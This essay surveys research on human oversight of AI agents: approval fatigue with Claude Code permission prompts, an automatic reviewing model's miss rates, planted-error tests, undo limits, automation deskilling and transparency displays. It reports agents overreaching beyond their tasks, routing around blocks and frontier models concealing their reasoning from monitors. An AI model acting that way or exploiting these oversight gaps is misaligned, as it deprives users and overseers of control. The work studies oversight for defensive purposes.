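In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's Maven, a military system that uses AI, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds across the whole force, but each review could have taken longer because people can work in parallel and can examine targets before a campaign starts. Ten reviewers working round the clock could have spent 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, and 100 reviewers could have spent almost two and a half hours. Accounts differ on how many reviewers there were.

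One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. If old intelligence was the cause, a longer review would have helped only if reviewers could see how old it was or compare it with newer intelligence.

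### Approval fatigue

When requests keep coming, people start to approve them without much thought. The best data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

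A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything. However, a plan offers more to disagree with than a single command.

A better test is whether people refuse a command they clearly should refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

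The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. But fatigue can't be the main explanation for the approvals, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts. Giving people more breaks would leave most of the problem in place. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), but participants who judged actions one by one still approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task, which is a lot for a control meant to stop such actions.

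Some approval prompts give people little chance to catch a harmful action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 31 of these, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt may show the command that runs a script but not what the script will do to the user's files. In 80, the action went through without review, sometimes because users had turned off prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

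Many users dismiss permission prompts or turn them off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of the 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss a prompt, and only three read prompts carefully. Among Claude Code users, 62% had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

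Repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. An agent that treats such approval as growing trust will misunderstand the people giving it. Developers may also use approvals to train the agent's next version. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that agents could then learn to produce confident, simplified summaries that tired people approve quickly, but it doesn't measure this risk.

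### From approving to interrupting

Many people change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had completed 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping the agent in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

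In effect, these users moved from management by consent to management by exception. Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. The reasons for interrupting partly fit this view, since 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. But the figures don't show how many harmful actions people let through, and users who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from other users to begin with.

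The length of a turn also limits how useful interrupting can be. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute has usually missed the chance to interrupt. By January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch closely for that long.

Agents can share the work of oversight by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

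### Automatic screening and its errors

Software can also handle most approvals. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no review, because reading changes nothing and the user can reverse the edits. Most other actions go to the reviewing model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions.

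The review has two steps. A fast first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower second check reconsiders only what the first one flagged. In March, Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Real actions beyond the user's wishes missed (52) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

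The second check reduced the number of harmless actions blocked from 850 to 40 in 10,000, but more than doubled the number of harmful actions missed. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly classified something the user had said as consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change without meaning that it could overwrite the code's shared history.

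In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked to just 943. The danger was evident from the commands themselves, so the experiment didn't test cases in which a person knows something that the software doesn't.

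Among real-world sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The mode may not explain this difference, because users chose which mode to use and the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

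When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the person takes over. This keeps interruptions rare. Cursor, a competing coding tool with a similar feature, blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and only about 7% of conversations lead to an interruption. But *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that looking for another way can feel like overreach if the user objected to the purpose of the action and not to the particular permission. For example, a group leader who stops her agent from emailing a manuscript to a journalist doesn't want it to send the journalist a link instead.

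### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

Since people can review only a few things well, a designer has to choose which ones. AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), an article by a design firm, proposes sorting actions in two ways:

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Act, keep a log and offer undo | Let a rule written in advance decide |
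| High stakes | Act, then report in a digest that the person reads at a set time | Ask a person to approve |

The firm offers no test of this scheme, but Anthropic's usage data suggests that it could greatly reduce the number of approvals. Of nearly a million agent actions in Anthropic's February analysis, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 300 actions an hour would take 2.4 irreversible ones. The supervisor in the queue model could finish 90% of those reviews within five minutes, but could never keep up with all 300. But an AI model classified the actions, and almost half were in software engineering, where people can reverse most changes. An agent that answers email all day would produce many more approval requests.

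The digest is the weakest part of the scheme, because actions can become irreversible before the person reads it. The commander has only 70 minutes to recall an aircraft, so a digest that arrives the next morning is too late. The system needs to record a deadline for reversing each action, and the digest has to reach the person well before the earliest one. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts could show whether the user can recover from an action, which would also help people decide which actions to check closely.

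People evidently find it hard to foresee what they will want to forbid when they write rules in advance. In the first sample from the experiment on user-written policies, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did, though the size of the difference is uncertain because only 16 of the 94 participants were in the policy group. Better software can help. In *Options, Not Clicks*, users granted limited permissions, such as sending email only to addresses at one company, 3.5 times as often with the researchers' own permission system as with the ordinary prompts.

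### Batches, drafts and stages

In a batch review, the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows the person all the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues favour this because people can judge related actions side by side. A research-group leader who sees five refusals in one list, for example, may notice that four went to students.

Batches also help people notice harm that no single step reveals. An agent may have permission to open the manuscripts folder, compress files and send attachments, and still leak a manuscript by doing all three in turn. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of information that an approval screen could include: the details of the action, the policy that applies to it, the steps that came before, and the combined consequence of all the steps. An ordinary approval prompt may include none of this information.

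Batching delays approval. If the supervisor reviews a batch every hour, actions wait 30 minutes on average and up to an hour. If the agent acts first and the batch only reports what it did, a mistake can spread for that long before the supervisor sees it. People may also be tempted to approve a large batch all at once, including the one bad item among 40.

With drafts, the agent prepares a message or a purchase and the person completes it. Nothing is sent or bought until the person acts, but the draft can still determine the outcome. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with an agent randomly assigned to favour certain options. The analysts went with the favoured option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, the analysts' independent judgement can't explain so much agreement. Mitchell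 and colleagues suggest having people record their own view before they see the agent's. That protects their judgement, but they must then do much of the thinking the agent was supposed to save them.

Staged execution splits an action into steps so that a mistake shows up while most of the harm can still be avoided. Suppose an agent has to email 2,000 customers about a price change, and it sends 20 messages, then waits an hour before sending the rest. If the price is wrong and one recipient in ten would complain within the hour, there is an 88% chance of at least one complaint. The company can then stop the other 1,980 messages, though it can't take back the first 20. Staging helps less when the harm takes weeks to appear, or when the first step does all the damage, as with a leaked password.

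To test whether any of these reviews work, an organisation can plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch, as Anthropic did with its testers. Approving a planted error must have no real effect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss an error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could use the results to judge employees, and that people may learn to look for the planted errors instead of the real ones.

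### What undo can and cannot restore

Undo works best on changes that nobody else has acted on yet. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, and the secretary agent can take a newsletter out of the archive. Once other people have acted on a change, reversing it restores the record but doesn't undo what they did. If the agent moves a meeting and later moves it back, a student may already have given up a work shift to attend at the new time.

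Nobody can undo a message that someone has read, a leaked secret or a weapon strike. The "undo send" button in many email programs works by holding the message for a few seconds before sending it, so it really offers a very short veto window. An agent that sends mail for someone else could hold each non-urgent message for an hour.

Other actions can be repaired but not reversed. A shop may refund a mistaken purchase, but the money can take days to come back, and a fraudster will not return it. Whether a deletion can be undone depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If it can only move mail to a bin that keeps it for 30 days, the user has a month to notice a mistake. If it can also empty the bin, the user may have no time, so emptying the bin should need its own approval.

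## Keeping the supervisor aware and able to take over

An undo button helps only if the supervisor notices the mistake in time and knows what to do about it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job weakens both abilities. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, whose designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to an operator, who usually had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

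### Why watching is poor preparation for taking over

Physical skills fade when people don't use them, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust a control and when. Bainbridge describes how a practised operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. An operator who has only watched for months may overshoot too, and then can't tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. People usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so operators whose skills have faded face a task that needs more skill than usual.

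People also learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they forget much of what they learn only in a classroom. When Bainbridge was writing, many of the people watching automated plants had once run them by hand, and there was already concern that their successors would never acquire the same skills. Similarly, a research-group leader who answered her own mail for 20 years can judge an agent's replies in a way that a new colleague who has always had an agent may not be able to.

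Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. People who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way and must act on very little information.

Supervisors can't stay aware of a machine's state by watching it constantly. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

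Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, an autopilot may hold an aircraft level while one engine slowly loses power, and the crew may not notice until the autopilot can't correct any further. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to report unusual corrections and to fail obviously.

Her argument drew on earlier research. Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had tested part of the argument directly in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules. The set-ups ranged from no help, through advice, to the program deciding everything. The program then failed, and all the participants had to decide without it.

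People who had let the program decide took longer to make their first decisions without it. They could still report basic facts about the situation, but they understood less of what those facts meant. Both effects were smaller for people who had kept some control. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it. On this account, showing a supervisor more data won't be enough if the supervisor never has to use it.

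### The dispute over the automation trade-off

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For every experiment, they calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and the results. The correlation is +1 if a measure rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls every time, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

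| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse recovery when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance.

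The effect seemed strongest in experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose the action. The correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90 in those experiments, but the exact figure is unreliable because only two of them appear to have measured performance after a failure. The result still matters here because a machine that acts ahead always chooses actions.

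Most of the participants were students doing tasks they had just learned. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that those four gave little support to the trade-off. But the 2014 analysis counted any difference that wasn't statistically significant as no difference. One of the four experiments had only six participants, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

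*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which eight crews of licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale control-room simulator. A program helped them carry out procedures with four degrees of automation, and in each scenario a relief valve stuck open. The crews' situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the failure.

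Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, gave five reasons for doubting that this result refuted their own (DOA stands for degree of automation):

- The valve failed, but the program that helped the crews did not give wrong advice or disappear. Such a program might well improve fault handling as long as it works.
- The experiment measured awareness by asking operators afterwards how important various readings had been. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
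- The operators themselves reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- Without a measure of routine performance, the experiment couldn't test the whole trade-off.

Jamieson and Skraaning responded to the objection about numbers by adding data from two more scenarios, and still found no effect on performance. The critics disagree about whether the valve fault was a realistic automation failure. Endsley accepts most of their objections, but thinks that a plant fault the automation can't handle is a realistic kind of automation failure.

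For proactive machines, how the automation fails may matter more than whether the operators are experts. When the valve stuck, the program in the simulator couldn't continue to the next step. The naval planner that lacks the commander's tip keeps going and sends aircraft to the wrong place while appearing to work normally. Designers can draw little reassurance about that case from the nuclear experiment, and they can't use the student experiments to estimate how large the effect would be for trained staff.

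Accident records show that experts lose track of automated systems. Endsley judged that 58% of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents involved poor awareness or being out of the loop. But a list of accidents leaves out the flights that automation made safer, so it can't show whether more automation is worse on balance. Research on partly automated driving has had mixed results, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025).

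A designer can therefore treat the trade-off as a risk and measure it with the people who will do the job. Measuring only their awareness isn't enough. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance, so a supervisor may score well on an awareness questionnaire and still take over badly.

### Is there enough time to take over?

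A more direct test is whether the supervisor can notice a mistake, understand it and act on it before the last recoverable point.

Suppose the naval planner wrongly turns an aircraft south, and after ten minutes it will be too far away to return before the boat arrives. The commander takes four minutes to notice the new course on the map, five to understand why it changed and see that the tip contradicts it, and two to get an order to the crew. That adds up to eleven minutes, so the correction comes too late. A display that alerts the commander to every unrequested change of course cuts the first step to one minute and the total to eight.

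| Arrangement | Notice | Understand | Act | Total | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 | No |
| Map and announcement | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Map and announcement, commander out of practice | 1 | 7 | 3 | 11 | No |

The last row shows that a system can pass the test when it is new and fail it a year later, even if the software hasn't changed. The commander may take longer to understand a route if they no longer plan routes by hand.

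The time limit runs from the moment the machine makes the mistake, which may be well before an alarm sounds. Many takeovers can also fail even when the average time is below the limit. If understanding the situation takes eight minutes instead of five in one case out of five, the average total is 8.6 minutes, but the slower cases take 11 minutes and the commander loses the boat.

An organisation can measure these times in drills, but people who expect a drill react faster. In experiments, participants often miss the first failure of an automated system and catch later ones more reliably. Drills should therefore be unannounced and varied. An organisation also needs many of them, because a supervisor who succeeds in 20 out of 20 drills could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

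Old results may also stop applying. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps a memory changes from week to week, even without an announced update. A commander may have learned to predict an agent that has since begun to use different sources or tools.

If a system fails the timing test, the designer can give the supervisor more time instead of a faster display. For example, the aircraft could circle for five minutes before leaving the area from which it can still return. The limit would then be 15 minutes, and even the commander with only a map would have time to correct the mistake. But whenever the prediction is right, the aircraft would use five more minutes of fuel and arrive later.

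Bainbridge's advice also depends on the time available. When stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If a process can safely run for several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong. For faster failures, the operator needs responses practiced until they take little thought, perhaps with the machine doing some of the steps. A failure that develops within seconds requires a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge concluded that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

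### Displays that show plans, reasons and uncertainty

An announcement helps the commander notice that an aircraft has turned, but not understand why. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed three levels of information that a machine should give the person supervising it. The naval planner's display might include:

| Level | What the display shows | Example |
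|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal and the current plan | Aircraft 2 is going south to intercept boats at 16:00. |
| 2 | The reasons | A storm will close the northern sector, and radar has picked up a fast boat heading south. |
| 3 | The expected result and the uncertainty | There is a 60% chance that the boats will come south. The latest informant report is from 11:00. |

The last line is probably the most useful to a commander who received a tip at 13:30, because it shows that the planner doesn't have the tip.

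Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested these levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and a program recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Each participant did eight missions with the first level of information, eight with the first two levels and eight with all three. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as intelligence or what the commander wanted, made the program's first choice wrong.

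Participants made better choices with more information, without a heavier workload or slower responses. They also trusted the program more. The experiment is similar to the problem of the commander's tip, but participants chose between plans before anything happened, so it didn't test whether they could spot a mistake in an action already under way.

An experiment published in *Human Factors* in 2025 did test that. In it, 192 participants supervised simulated air traffic while a program kept aircraft from coming too close to each other. The program failed once. Participants who also had a display that highlighted possible conflicts noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those with the program alone, and the share who missed it was eight percentage points lower.

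The display did harm when it and the program failed together. The share of participants who missed the conflict was then 15 percentage points higher than in the group that had never had highlighting, probably because participants had come to rely on the highlighting to know where to look. A display is therefore safer if it doesn't depend on the same data and software as the decision it helps people check. If the naval planner and its warning screen both use the morning's forecast, an error in that forecast will affect the plan and remove the warning.

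### When explanations raise misplaced trust

An explanation can make people more willing to accept an AI's wrong answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), participants made decisions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept its recommendations, right or wrong.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with advice from a program that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced people's reliance on bad advice when they made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze. People had little reason to study an explanation that took nearly as much effort as solving the maze themselves.

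By that standard, "the forecast strongly favours the south" is a poor explanation because it gives the commander nothing to check. A good explanation would include the time of the latest informant report, which the commander can compare with the time of the tip in a few seconds.

People also judge explanations by their style. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Explanations may be wrong, and reading one first may make it harder for a person to form an independent view.

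Many AI agents write out their reasoning as they work, but a supervisor could read all of it and still not find the step that led to a mistake. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

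A display is more reliable when it is based on independent records of what the agent did, such as a mail server's log. But these records can't show what the agent will do next, so they help the supervisor more with undoing actions than with preventing them.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". As people hand over more work, they get less practice in looking for evidence, doubting claims and comparing explanations. This weakens the judgement they need to supervise the agent, and approval fatigue makes them use it less.

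The evidence comes from other researchers' studies and from developers' own accounts. Some of it supports the first half of the argument well, because it shows that people rely too much on automated advice, even experts when a task lies slightly outside their field. Evidence of lasting decline is more limited. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they might only have been making less effort at the time. Several of the other studies concern chatbots or tools that give a single answer, and using these is different from supervising an agent for months.

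A stronger test would follow two similar groups of employees for a year, one supervising agents and the other still doing the work themselves, and then compare how well each group finds errors. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on cognitive decline in different settings.

Most of the paper's proposals are meant to keep people's judgement active. At important moments, the system could ask the supervisor what evidence would change their mind. Supervisors could choose when to see the AI's answer, or work without it. An employer could watch for reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. It could also have each action checked by someone who doesn't benefit from its approval, and drop output targets that reward quick approval. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these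 measures, but they haven't tested a combination.

One of the three objections they answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts, so its supervisor has to keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. People do adapt to some extent. Experienced Claude Code users, for example, interrupted more often, but nobody has measured whether they also miss fewer harmful actions.

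Mitchell and colleagues agree with critics that better explanations and records are necessary, but these are not enough. A supervisor needs sound judgement to use an explanation, and no screen design makes up for a shift that is too long or a supervisor who doesn't know the subject.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability and current rules require oversight anyway. They also doubt that a perfect agent is possible, because users want conflicting things. This is a good reason to keep people responsible for goals and serious decisions, but a weaker one for having them check every command, given that Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than its human testers did.

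### How much skill do people lose?

The most widely discussed measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out adenomas. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and after the system was introduced they did some examinations with it and some without it.

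| Period and method | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without the AI, their detection rate was six percentage points lower than before, a fall of about a fifth. The drop appeared within months and is what one would expect if they had come to depend on the system.

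But the researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so something else may have changed. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have had less time or seen different patients. The rate with the AI was also lower than the earlier rate without it. Loss of skill can't easily explain that unless the doctors were searching less carefully even with the AI's help.

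Airline pilots keep some flying skills longer than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' instrument scanning and handling of the controls were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

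This partly contradicts Bainbridge's concern about manual control but supports the one about knowledge. It also suggests that the naval commander should practise judging whether a forecast still makes sense, because that skill may fade. Entering a new route is a simple skill that will probably last.

### Practice, planted errors and rotation

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. A basic simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training should also cover general ways of solving problems. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

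In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested whether brief manual practice helps people notice automation failures. Participants flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system watched the engines, and at first they detected few of its failures. Some then did the engine task themselves for ten minutes before handing it back. Afterwards, they detected significantly more failures than participants whose engine task stayed automated throughout. The experiment shows that practice can restore attention, but it lasted only 90 minutes, so it doesn't show whether practice preserves skill for years.

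In the colonoscopy study, the doctors' detection rate fell even though they still did 47% of their examinations without the AI, far more unaided work than most employers would schedule. If skill loss was the cause, occasional practice may not prevent it. Feedback might make the practice more useful, for example if a colleague or the AI checked a recording afterwards and pointed out what the doctor had missed.

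Planted errors address a different problem, which is that people overlook things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in images resembling airport luggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe and others later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people perform better when targets became rare again.

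Seeing a machine make errors during training can also help. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey found that people who had seen a diagnostic program fail in training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An organisation can reduce that risk by telling supervisors that some errors are planted and identifying each one straight after the review. If the research-group leader's agent shows her 200 drafts with three planted errors and one real one, she can then see that its own error rate was one in 200, rather than the four in 200 she would otherwise have assumed.

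The case for rotating supervisors is based on old evidence about attention. In Norman Mackworth's watchkeeping experiments of the 1940s, people detected fewer signals after the first half hour, but those who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests avoided the decline. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving supervisors between tasks, and between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, but they don't report a trial of this with people who oversee AI agents.

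Rotation also takes extra staff time when the incoming supervisor needs time to understand the situation. If each watch lasts 30 minutes and the next supervisor needs 15 minutes beside the current one, every half hour of supervision takes 45 minutes of staff time. Longer watches need fewer handovers but let attention fade. A good handover display could shorten the overlap, provided the incoming supervisor also has to use the information, for example by predicting the planner's next move before seeing it.

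Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested the effect of asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, they had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to choose first, some had to wait for the advice, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chooses its approval screen by customer satisfaction could therefore easily reject the most effective one.
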